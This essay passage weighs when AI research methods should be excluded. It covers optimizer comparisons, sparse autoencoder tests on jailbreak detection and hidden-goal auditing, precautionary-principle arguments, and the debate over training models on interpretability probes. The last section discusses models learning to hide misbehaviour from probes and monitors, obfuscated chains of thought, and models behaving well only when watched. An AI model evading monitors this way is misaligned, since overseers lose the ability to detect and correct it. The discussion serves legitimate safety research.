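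The winner can also depend on what the test holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings each for Muon and AdamW, then ran the best ones in five matched pairs on each of four small tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, averaged over the run, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language by 3–7%. Their version of Muon was slow, and its calculations took more than half of the training time. They warn against applying the timings to large models, where better software can remove most of the delay.

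The study also measured the effect of limited tuning. A user who could try only one of the 23 combinations, chosen at random, would do 13.7% worse than the best with Muon and 7.5% worse with AdamW. With ten tries, both figures fall below 1%. So an outsider who tries each method once gives them equal effort, but AdamW is more likely to look good.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the numbers in a language model's activations have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept a person could recognise, and that together the features would give a readable account of what the model was representing.

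Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the features against, so for a long time researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how well they could reconstruct the activations from few features. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a more practical test, which was to detect harmful user requests, including those hidden inside jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They chose this task partly because they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. A classifier that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so cope better with new jailbreaks.

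The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect. A classifier using a single feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on data similar to its training set but clearly worse on the new set, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental patterns in the datasets, such as differences in formatting, which it then removed. The team pointed out that removing them slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them.

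*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that simple methods were hard to beat. Sparse autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of baseline methods brought no consistent improvement. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It said it was not giving up on the tool and did not think everyone else should stop. It also said that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones.

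Neel Nanda (2025), who runs the team, explained the decision in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*. He had already lost hope that sparse autoencoders would perfectly decipher a model, but he did not think that was reason enough to stop, because an imperfect tool can still help make AI safer. He changed his priorities because so much investment had not produced impressive practical results. If he had demanded perfection, he would have given up before testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice.

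Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether the test was fair, arguing that even a flawless sparse autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the autoencoder had found the right concepts. He would rather let people read the features and decide which ones the classifier should ignore. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so losing to a linear probe still counts against the tool. I think both are right. The result is good evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent, but much weaker evidence about tasks in which a person has to understand the features.

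Sparse autoencoders did better on one such job. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team had a sparse autoencoder. However, he had earlier called the comparison somewhat unfair to other methods, because researchers had spent a year getting good at sparse autoencoders and no comparable time on finding hidden goals without them. Marks himself said that searching the training data by meaning later turned out to be a strong baseline for the same task.

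Nanda's account in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, fits these results. He said sparse autoencoders do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but he finds them "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on and need ideas they would not have thought of.

Researchers have also found serious problems with the usual tests. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, partly random autoencoders scored almost as well on standard measures as properly trained ones, so a good score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found real features.

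Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the most widely used set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. He trained four similar variants of one autoencoder from three random starting points each. On nine of the measures, each starting point produced a different winner, and only seven of the 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Two kinds of score sometimes fell during training, as if training made the autoencoder worse. A researcher who relied on a single run could therefore have rejected a real improvement or spent years building on a method that was no better.

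Research on sparse autoencoders has continued despite all this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that much of the disagreement comes from differences in tasks, baselines and settings. In one study it discusses, a simple method for controlling a model's output language scored 84.5 and its sparse-autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers of the model, which may explain part of the gap. In an experiment on artificial data, one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when it could use 20 at a time but 23.4% when it could use 50, so a team that tried only the second setting would have reported a failure.

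### Not adopting a method, and abandoning it

A developer who keeps using AdamW has not excluded Muon, since other people can still improve Muon. The proposer of a new method should bear the burden of proof before a developer adopts it, because the proposer usually knows the method best and has the most reason to exaggerate, while the developer bears the loss if the claim is false. The burden should move to the sceptic before a whole field abandons a method, because a mistake would be as hard to discover as it was for Zollman's doctors. Both rules can apply to the same method at once, so if the evidence is inconclusive, most developers keep the baseline and a few teams keep working on the alternative.

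*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the research behind *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, calls continued work reasonable for anyone with a promising idea for better sparse autoencoders, but distinguishes this from believing that the current ones are great. The DeepMind team's decision to reassign its own researchers went further than refusing to adopt a tool, but did not ask the field to abandon it. A team making that decision needs only a good reason to expect more from other work, since everyone else remains free to disagree.

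It is more reasonable to ask a sceptic to test the method on a task its supporters accept, with settings they consider good, and rule out the smallest gain that would make it worth having than to ask for proof that no future version could ever work. Nanda admits that someone could find a "magic tweak" tomorrow, though he thinks it unlikely. In the example with a 1-point gain, ruling out the gain takes as many runs as proving it. If the method adds nothing, the sceptic needs about 63 runs of each method for an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point improvement with 95% confidence.

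The sceptic should also try to explain the failure, because a method that seems to fail at scale may have a fixable flaw in its implementation. When Khona and colleagues trained a 621-million-parameter model with the standard version of SOAP, the loss jumped around early in training and then recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training broke down and the result was much worse than with AdamW. The researchers traced the problem to a shortcut in SOAP, which updated part of its calculation only every ten steps or so and left out the newest information. Once they updated that part at every step with current information, the jumps disappeared and SOAP performed about as well as Muon.

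Supporters can abuse this standard by blaming every bad result on poor tuning. The best protection is for them to say before the test which result would change their minds. Nanda's team now does something similar with its own ideas. Its researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then look for an objective task to test whether they have found anything useful. If they haven't, they try another approach or another problem.

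### Methods that need large models

The optimizer Muon shows that small teams can get others to consider a new method. According to a blog post by varunneal, Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and competitors have since cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2. Anyone could check the result cheaply, and the baseline kept improving because every competitor wanted to beat it. Large companies then tried Muon on their own models. PyTorch, which makes a popular AI software library, lists the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models trained with it.

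But Muon already had a visible advantage in small models. A method that helps only very large models would lose such a contest, and its inventors would have no results to persuade anyone to pay for a larger test. Even Muon has a mild version of this problem. Khona and colleagues found that its advantage grows with batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step, as AdamW gets worse at very large batches while Muon holds up. Teams with only a few chips tend to use small batches. Wen and colleagues think small batches largely explain why a study by Semenov and colleagues, run mostly on one to eight chips, ranked two other optimizers above Muon.

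A small team's best option is to measure how the gap between the methods changes with model size and to predict the result of the next run before starting it. The prediction is more convincing if a theory explains why the gain should appear late, and if the team adjusts the settings as models grow using rules like those of Qiu and colleagues. This evidence can still be wrong, as the 2025 forecast for Muon shows, and it can't replace a large run.

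Small teams alone probably can't fairly test a method that works only at large scale. Their negative results are a good reason not to use it in small models, but a poor reason for a large laboratory to rule it out, particularly if the method's supporters predicted those results. Somebody with enough computing power has to run the test, and companies have little reason to do so for an outsider's idea unless the possible saving is large. Public funders could pay for a few such runs each year, choosing methods whose supporters have committed in advance to a prediction that could fail.

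## When can a possible harm justify exclusion before it is shown?

Waiting for proof is harder to defend when a method might hurt people who never chose it, because the proof may come only from an accident that hurts them. Small island states argued this way in the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science of global warming was less settled than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador told the other delegates that "the proof, we fear, will kill us" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

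The precautionary principle generalises this argument. It holds that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has established it scientifically. Its supporters disagree about how far to take this, particularly whether uncertainty should shift the burden of proof or only lower the standard of proof.

### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This lowers the standard of proof for a restriction but leaves the burden on those proposing it, who must still identify a serious threat and a cost-effective way to reduce it.

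The strong form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the resulting statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if cause and effect remain partly unproved. Whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof." The harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible, nor the precaution cost-effective.

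In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) points out that the effect of a burden of proof depends on what the person who bears it has to show. He reproduces four versions of the precautionary principle listed by another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented case, a training method that might make models more deceptive.

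| Version | Rule | The suspect training method |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty alone is no bar to regulation | A regulator may restrict it before anyone has proved harm |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which harm has appeared | Developers may use it only in models much smaller than those that caused concern |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Developers may use it with the strongest known monitoring |
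| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody may use it until its supporters have made their case |

Only the last two versions put the burden of proof on the method's supporters, and the penalty for failing to meet it is much lighter in one than in the other.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject. He objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with the disease. The strong form would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it, since either could cause harm. Likewise, a ban on an unfamiliar AI architecture would leave developers with the familiar one,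 which might also cause an accident.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this for psychological reasons. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry about the dangers that come to mind most easily, and forget that regulation has side effects. Governments are also less consistent about precaution than they claim. In one comparison he cites, Europe was more precautionary than the United States about hormones in beef but less so about mad cow disease.

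For the weak form, he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. This makes it hard to justify excluding a research direction on mere suspicion, because the appropriate response would be to study the method, which a complete exclusion prevents.

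*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form of the principle by arguing that it makes firms research the risks of what they sell. This is an advantage, since companies otherwise have little reason to look for problems with their own products. But it depends on letting them do the research, because no one can prove that a method is safe without being allowed to study it.

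Philosophers have also tried to settle the matter formally. Rush Stewart (2021), in *General Cautions about Precaution*, reports that some found Martin Peterson's case against precautionary decision rules convincing, while Boyer-Kassem replied that its assumptions were too restrictive.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes the critics' argument that the principle's weak form is trivial and its strong form contradicts itself. He rejects several easy replies. One is to ignore any risk below a minimum level of evidence, but the side effects of a precaution may reach that level too. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision, which would let a surgeon prescribe antibiotics to prevent infection without counting the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant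 harm.

In his own version, anyone who invokes the principle must state the kind of harm, the amount of evidence and the proposed precaution. For example, a rule might be that if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, people should switch to an alternative where feasible. The precaution must pass two tests. Under "consistency", the same rule must not also recommend against the precaution. Under "efficiency", people should choose the cheapest of the precautions that remain.

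Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how Steel applies the principle to climate change. Steel argues that warming could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1–3.5% of world output by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A rule against possible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and does not also rule it out. Manson objects that Steel never clearly defines "catastrophic" or explains how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. He also worries that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because scientists, governments and regulators would each add their own caution.

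A ban on AI research has more trouble passing the consistency test than a carbon tax does. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is mainly about how AI could lead to human extinction, but it notes that safe and powerful AI could also help prevent other catastrophes. If the mere possibility that a research direction would cause a catastrophe is enough to ban it, the mere possibility that it would prevent one is enough to oppose the ban. A supporter of the ban therefore has to set a higher standard of evidence, then show that the danger meets it and the lost protection does not. Steel's reply saves the principle from contradiction, but the people who invoke it still bear part of the burden of proof.

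### The proactionary principle

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), Max More, a philosopher and advocate of human enhancement, argues that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden of proof should fall on people who propose restrictions. In his view, they should count the benefits a restriction would destroy as fully as the harms it would prevent, and should consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly likely. He claims that widespread precaution in the past would have left the world without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

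He prefers the common law approach, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. This works well for ordinary accidents, but badly if the damage exceeds what the company that caused it can pay, and not at all if nobody is left to sue.

More also wants decision-makers to prioritise certain threats over uncertain ones, and irreversible damage over temporary damage. The worst harms feared from AI are both uncertain and irreversible, so they rank low on the first criterion and high on the second. He would break the tie by choosing the measure with the highest expected value, but people disagree about the probabilities needed to calculate it.

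He wants every decision to come with a trigger for reconsidering it once conditions may have changed, a rule that would be useful to both camps. It matters especially in research, because a field that drops a good method, as Zollman's doctors did, may otherwise have no occasion to reconsider it.

How much evidence people demand before acting also depends on what they stand to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares the two principles and observes that companies benefit from fossil fuel production without bearing the full burden of the contamination. People who are worried about their water have more reason to want delay. Similarly, an AI company's investors would receive much of the profit from a risky method while everyone else shared the danger.

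### Precaution applied to AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they put extinction from AI in the last group. They argue that governments have to act even on threats in this group, because precaution has become a general principle of international law and the human right to life requires states to prevent foreseeable deaths. They cite a ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that a state must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

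They would also like to move the burden of proof to AI developers, who have most of the relevant information. They think no AI product should reach the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. They admit that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to infer a reversed burden of proof from a precautionary approach. A more modest reading is that precaution permits restrictions without requiring them. A government could then defend a restriction by citing a respected minority of scientists, as the World Trade Organization's appeals body allowed in a dispute over asbestos.

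The case for a duty to act on a possible catastrophe is stronger than the case for the proposed standard. Nobody fully understands any large neural network, so the standard, applied literally, would keep all of them off the market. It is also meant for products being sold, so it need not apply to a contained study.

The main opponents of precautionary regulation weigh the certain benefits of AI against its speculative harms. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, wants to postpone regulation of extinction risk until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues answer with Sunstein's later work, in which he accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, but still wants regulators to choose the least costly way of reducing the risk. Waiting makes sense only if regulators are likely to learn enough before the harm occurs,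 and McGinnis needs a reason to expect that.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) places the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show that their technology is safe when they deploy it and for as long as it operates. He also suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence, but not on other AI research. He concedes that the evidence is weaker for superintelligent systems than for existing ones, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. To those who point out that most AI researchers are unworried, he replies that scientific majorities have been wrong before, as with continental drift. Kitcher used the same episode to defend unpopular research. Both arguments can use it because it shows only that experts can be wrong, which could mean that they worry too little or too much.

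A rule against every research direction with a possible bad side effect would exclude far too much. Critch and Krueger examined 29 directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI, including ways to make models explainable and to shut them down safely, and discussed the possible side effects of each. They write that leaving out every direction with possible side effects would have produced "a very empty document". They think it is very hard to forecast whether a direction will raise the risk to society, but researchers may still be able to steer it somewhere safer.

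### How likely does the harm have to be?

If possible harm is not enough for exclusion and certainty is too much to ask, the threshold has to lie somewhere between. Kaplan's reasoning about criminal trials can locate it. Let p be the probability that a method is harmful, B the benefit of allowing it if it is harmless, and H the loss if it is harmful. Excluding the method is worth 0, and allowing it is worth

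(1 − p) × B − p × H.

This is negative, so exclusion is better, when

p > B / (B + H).

Suppose B is 10 and H is 190. The threshold is then 10/200, or 5%. If the method has a 10% chance of being harmful, allowing it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = −10, so excluding it is better, even though it is probably harmless.

These numbers and all those in the calculations that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured B, H or p for a real research direction.

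The formula shows why neither Wingspread nor More can be right about every method. If the possible loss equals the possible benefit, the threshold is 50%, and a critic should have to show that harm is more likely than not. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.1%, and the method's supporters should have to show that the probability of harm is below that.

Sunstein's objection fits into the same calculation. Suppose exclusion could also lead to the loss of 190, with probability q, perhaps because the work moves to a less careful developer. Exclusion is then worth −190q instead of 0. With p at 10%, exclusion is still better than allowing the method as long as q is below about 5.3%. Anyone who proposes a ban therefore needs some estimate of q, even if H is enormous, because H multiplies both p and q.

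Being unsure about p doesn't favour either side in this calculation. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should make the same immediate choice as someone who is confident that it is 10%, but the unsure person has more to gain from learning more about p.

### Testing before deciding

Besides allowing or excluding the method, researchers could run a contained test without exposing anyone else to the method. The test reduces the payoff by 1, catches 80% of harmful methods and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With p at 10%, the possible results are as follows.

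| | Passes the test | Test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (90%) | 81% | 9% |
| Harmful (10%) | 2% | 8% |

If the method passes, the chance that it is harmful falls from 10% to 2/83, or about 2.4%, which is below the 5% threshold. If the test flags it, the chance rises to 8/17, or about 47%. So people should use the method if it passes and exclude it otherwise. The value of testing first is

0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 − 1 = 3.3.

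Testing the method first is worth 3.3, compared with 0 for excluding it at once and −10 for allowing it at once. The 3.3 advantage over exclusion is the value of the information after subtracting the cost of the test. The information has value because the result can change the decision.

A mediocre test is much less useful when the possible harm is catastrophic. If H were 500 instead of 190, the threshold would be about 2%, and a method that had passed would still be too risky to use, so the test could not change the decision and would be worthless even if it were free. If H were 19,000, a test with the same price and false-alarm rate would have to miss fewer than about one harmful method in 270 to be worth running. People who fear an extreme outcome can therefore reasonably reject a moderately reliable test, but they should be able to say how reliable a test would have to be to change their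 minds.

The calculation also assumes that people obey the result. They may not. Once a company has spent money on developing a method, its managers may want to use it anyway, or another company may copy it from the published study. Let r be the chance that somebody uses the method whatever the test shows. With probability 1 − r, people follow the result, which is worth 4.3 before the cost of the test. With probability r, they use the method regardless, which is worth −10. The value of the research is then

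(1 − r) × 4.3 − r × 10 − 1 = 3.3 − 14.3r.

This is positive only while r is below about 23%. Above that, excluding the research is better than doing it, even though the test itself is safe and informative. The same worry, that a study could teach others how to do damage, has contributed to research halts in biology.

A common reply is that someone would have used the method anyway. If r would be just as large without the research, the comparison changes. Doing nothing is now worth −10r instead of 0, and the research adds

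3.3 − 14.3r − (−10r) = 3.3 − 4.3r,

which is positive until r reaches about 77%. For any r between 23% and 77%, then, the decision turns on whether the research creates the danger or only studies a danger that already exists. A supporter of the research should have to give evidence for the second possibility, since "someone else will do it" is an easy thing for an ambitious researcher to believe.

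Researchers can also try to lower r by working on small models, keeping the weights private, or publishing the test result without the recipe. If these measures would bring r well below 23%, requiring them is better than excluding the research.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversibility matters mainly because it raises H. Suppose developers could notice the harm quickly and withdraw the method, reducing H from 190 to 20. The threshold rises to 33%, and with p at 10%, allowing the method is worth +7. Testing first is worth slightly less, 6.7, because the test costs money and blocks some harmless methods. For harms that people can detect and reverse, More's advice to go ahead and fix problems along the way can be right.

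Waiting until a harm is shown is bad advice when people can't reverse the harm. A laboratory can stop an experiment on its own computers, but it can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A temporary exclusion usually leaves more options open, since the laboratory can run the experiment next year. But delay can also cause harm, some of it permanent, such as deaths that the excluded method would have prevented.

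Some disputes over irreversibility are about what the word means. Manson notes that Steel calls damage irreversible when recovery takes a long time, and asks how long is too long. For an AI method, more specific questions would help, such as who could stop using it, how soon they would notice the harm, and how much damage would remain after they stopped.

### The unilateralist's curse

The calculations are for a single decision-maker. In practice, several laboratories may be able to use the same method, and each decides for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much action even if everyone wants only the common good. The most optimistic laboratory goes first, and it may be the most optimistic because it has made a mistake.

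Suppose that a method is harmful and that ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Suppose ten laboratories independently judge whether a method is too harmful to use, and each is right nine times out of ten. If the method is too harmful, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one laboratory will use it. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would make their mistakes together and that chance would be closer to 10%, but all ten might then use the method.

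Outside laboratories can also contribute to r. If each laboratory that reads a study has an independent 10% chance of using the method regardless of the result, two of them bring r to 19%, and the research in the earlier example is still worth doing. A third brings r to 27%, and the research is no longer worth doing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. Laboratories could pool their evidence before deciding, give less weight to their own judgement when others disagree, or accept a joint decision. If at least six of the ten had to judge the method safe before anyone used it, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall from 65% to about 0.015%, again assuming independent mistakes.

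Giving every laboratory a veto would be a poor way to apply this principle. If each of ten laboratories independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless method dangerous, at least one would block it about 65% of the time. An informal taboo can have the same effect if a few alarmed people can make a topic disreputable.

Conformity conflicts less than it seems to with the case for pluralism, which depends on a few researchers ignoring the majority. Bostrom and colleagues are concerned with initiatives that significantly affect other people. When du Toit kept working on continental drift, the worst likely result was that he would waste his career. A dissenter who releases a dangerous model makes everyone bear the consequences of a mistake. So laboratories have good reason to disagree freely about what to study in containment, and much less reason to act alone on the results.

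### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer is among the hardest cases for precaution. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Interpretability research might reveal a dangerous flaw or show a company how to make its next model more powerful. Some people in the field therefore argue that certain safety research does more harm than good.

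*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) checked how closely scores on benchmarks that claim to measure safety followed general capabilities and training compute across dozens of chat models. Many of the correlations were high. A company could therefore build a more capable model by ordinary means, see its safety score rise, and present the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper aims to measure "differential" progress, which improves safety more than it improves other things.

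A new technique might raise a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 70 while also making the model more capable. If other models at the new level of capability typically score 69, we would expect nine of those ten points from any model that capable, and only one needs a separate explanation.

These correlations show that a benchmark may be measuring the wrong thing, so they are mainly evidence about whether a method has added any safety of its own. They don't prove that safety research does harm, or that the researchers who use the benchmark have made AI more capable, because the models might have improved for unrelated reasons. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They measured the chat models of 2024, so the figures may be different for today's far more capable systems.

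Judging the harm would require comparing how much the research lowers risk with how much it raises it. Suppose a project produces a safety technique and a way to train models more cheaply. The safety technique lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points in each company that adopts it, while cheaper training raises the risk by 1 point in every company, because all of them adopt it. If the companies are equally risky, the project reduces the total risk only if more than half of them adopt the safety technique. Publishing the two findings separately, or sharing the training method with fewer people, could affect the risk more than the decision to fund the project.

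Researchers who seek funding for work they say improves safety should have to show an improvement among models of similar capability. Failing to show this could justify denying a grant, but it would not show that the work is dangerous. Critics who want to exclude the work as harmful should have to show that it contributes substantially to capabilities and that companies would not soon have made the same gains without it. Critch and Krueger raise a danger that either side could miss. A safety technique that works on current models but fails on more powerful ones can give people false confidence, even if it contributes nothing to capabilities.

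## Should a model's internals be used to train it?

Developers can train a model as usual and then check it with a probe for dishonesty, or they can use the probe's readings during training to push the model towards honesty. Many AI safety researchers believe that training on the probe's readings makes the probe unreliable as a check, and some oppose even research on this kind of training. This became a public dispute in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire announced a programme for shaping models through their internals and Neel Nanda defended research in the area.

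### "The most forbidden technique"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the taboo in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is to train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on the interpretability techniques used to analyse that method. Developers need those techniques to detect when a model is misbehaving, and training against them can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had made the same argument in 2022.

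Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI paper reporting experiments on chains of thought. OpenAI recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models, but hoped that future research would find a safe way to train on them. Mowshowitz's rule is much broader because it has no end date and covers model internals as well as written reasoning.

The rule is also very hard to obey. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model as a violation, so a developer who reads a chain of thought, notices a bug in a training exercise and fixes it has broken the rule slightly. OpenAI accepted that such fixes might have a small effect, but had found no evidence of one. Training only on the model's output isn't completely safe either, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that it can make written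 reasoning harder to monitor.

### Goodfire's plan

Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath set out the company's new programme, called "intentional design", in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He complains that developers train a model, test it, change something and train again without seeing what each piece of data teaches. He wants to use interpretability to see this during training and to choose which lessons the model keeps. Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

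His example is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics, but it also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient, which measures how small changes inside the model would affect its error on the text, and which the training algorithm follows when it adjusts the weights. Goodfire compares the gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary-building tool that Nanda's team had tested on harmful requests. Each feature gets the score

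s = average over the text of a × (f · g),

where f is the feature's direction in the model's activations, a is how active the feature is at a given point in the text, and g is the gradient there. The product f · g is large when the two point in similar directions. A feature with a large score is one that this text would change a lot, and because features have labels in plain English, a developer can read the list and decide to keep the mathematics and drop the pirate.

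McGrath acknowledges that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Under Goodfire's principle of "not fighting backprop", developers should give the training algorithm more than one thing it could learn, rather than oppose what it would learn from the data. McGrath writes that some algorithms do this but doesn't explain in the essay how they work.

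Goodfire's main evidence is an early result on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It used a hallucination probe to reward a model, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model hallucinated less, and the improvement lasted through billions of tokens of training. To the company's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is good evidence against the claim that training on a probe always ruins the probe, but weaker evidence about deliberate deception, which may be harder to train away.

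Goodfire's plan drew criticism on LessWrong. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson asked whether the company was managing the risks properly. Benson thought that choosing among the parts of a gradient differs in structure from penalising bad thoughts, but didn't know whether the difference matters. One commenter, JBlack, answered that it would matter only if developers could correctly interpret every part, which they can't. Another, khafra, compared the plan to a really clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

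### Nanda's defence of the research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda says he doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks not finding out would be a clear mistake. He also finds the taboo on this research odd, because it is a fairly normal area of safety research in which he and several other groups have already worked.

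He thinks the method could help because some of what developers want is hard to specify through behaviour. A model may behave well for the right reasons or only because it detects that it is being watched, and the difference may be easiest to see in its internals.

Nanda then accuses the critics of an "isolated demand for rigor", which means holding one thing to a strict standard that people don't apply to similar things. All training takes a proxy for good behaviour and pushes the model towards it. By convention, developers may do this with a model's behaviour but not with its chain of thought, and hardly anyone has tried it with internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He thinks the answer depends on facts researchers don't yet have.

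One commenter replied that developers who train on behaviour can still check whether the improvement is real by looking at the chain of thought and then the internals. If they train directly on the internals and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing further back to check. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the computer scientist John Wentworth thinks it is bad to train even against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His view also avoids the charge of inconsistency.

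The commenter shows that internals differ from behaviour, but assumes that internals are a single test that breaks all at once. Nanda doubts this. If training defeats simple probes, more complex ones might still work, and so might activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda admits that all of these methods may turn out to be fragile, but wrote that he is "pretty scared of tabooing" promising research on ungrounded assumptions.

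His last argument is that interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work as a test. He knows of no lie detector he trusts. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models, and he considers the uses they describe experimental. He once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but abandoned that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025).

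This argument is weaker than the others. A test that isn't reliable today may become reliable later, and developers who get used to training on internals now could spoil it before then. The argument also counts against some of the uses he wants to study. If a lie detector is too unreliable to audit a model, developers should hesitate to train a model on its readings, though they have less reason to hesitate over methods that don't depend on detecting lies.

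### More and less worrying uses

"Using internals in training" covers several methods. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss, so the training algorithm can calculate exactly which changes would lower the score. They can use the score only as a reward, in which case the algorithm doesn't get that information. Or they can alter the activations directly while the model trains, for example by removing an unwanted concept. They can also do any of these while regularly retraining the probe.

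Nanda is most hopeful about methods that influence which of several possible lessons a model learns from its data. If a model can do well on a task only by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model has another good way to do the task, the intervention only has to make the model less likely to learn the unwanted way, which is much easier.

He worries more about retraining the probe, say every 100 steps. Developers who train against a frozen probe can probably build a new one afterwards that still works, but repeatedly updating the probe puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. Unfortunately, he thinks retraining would also make the method more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

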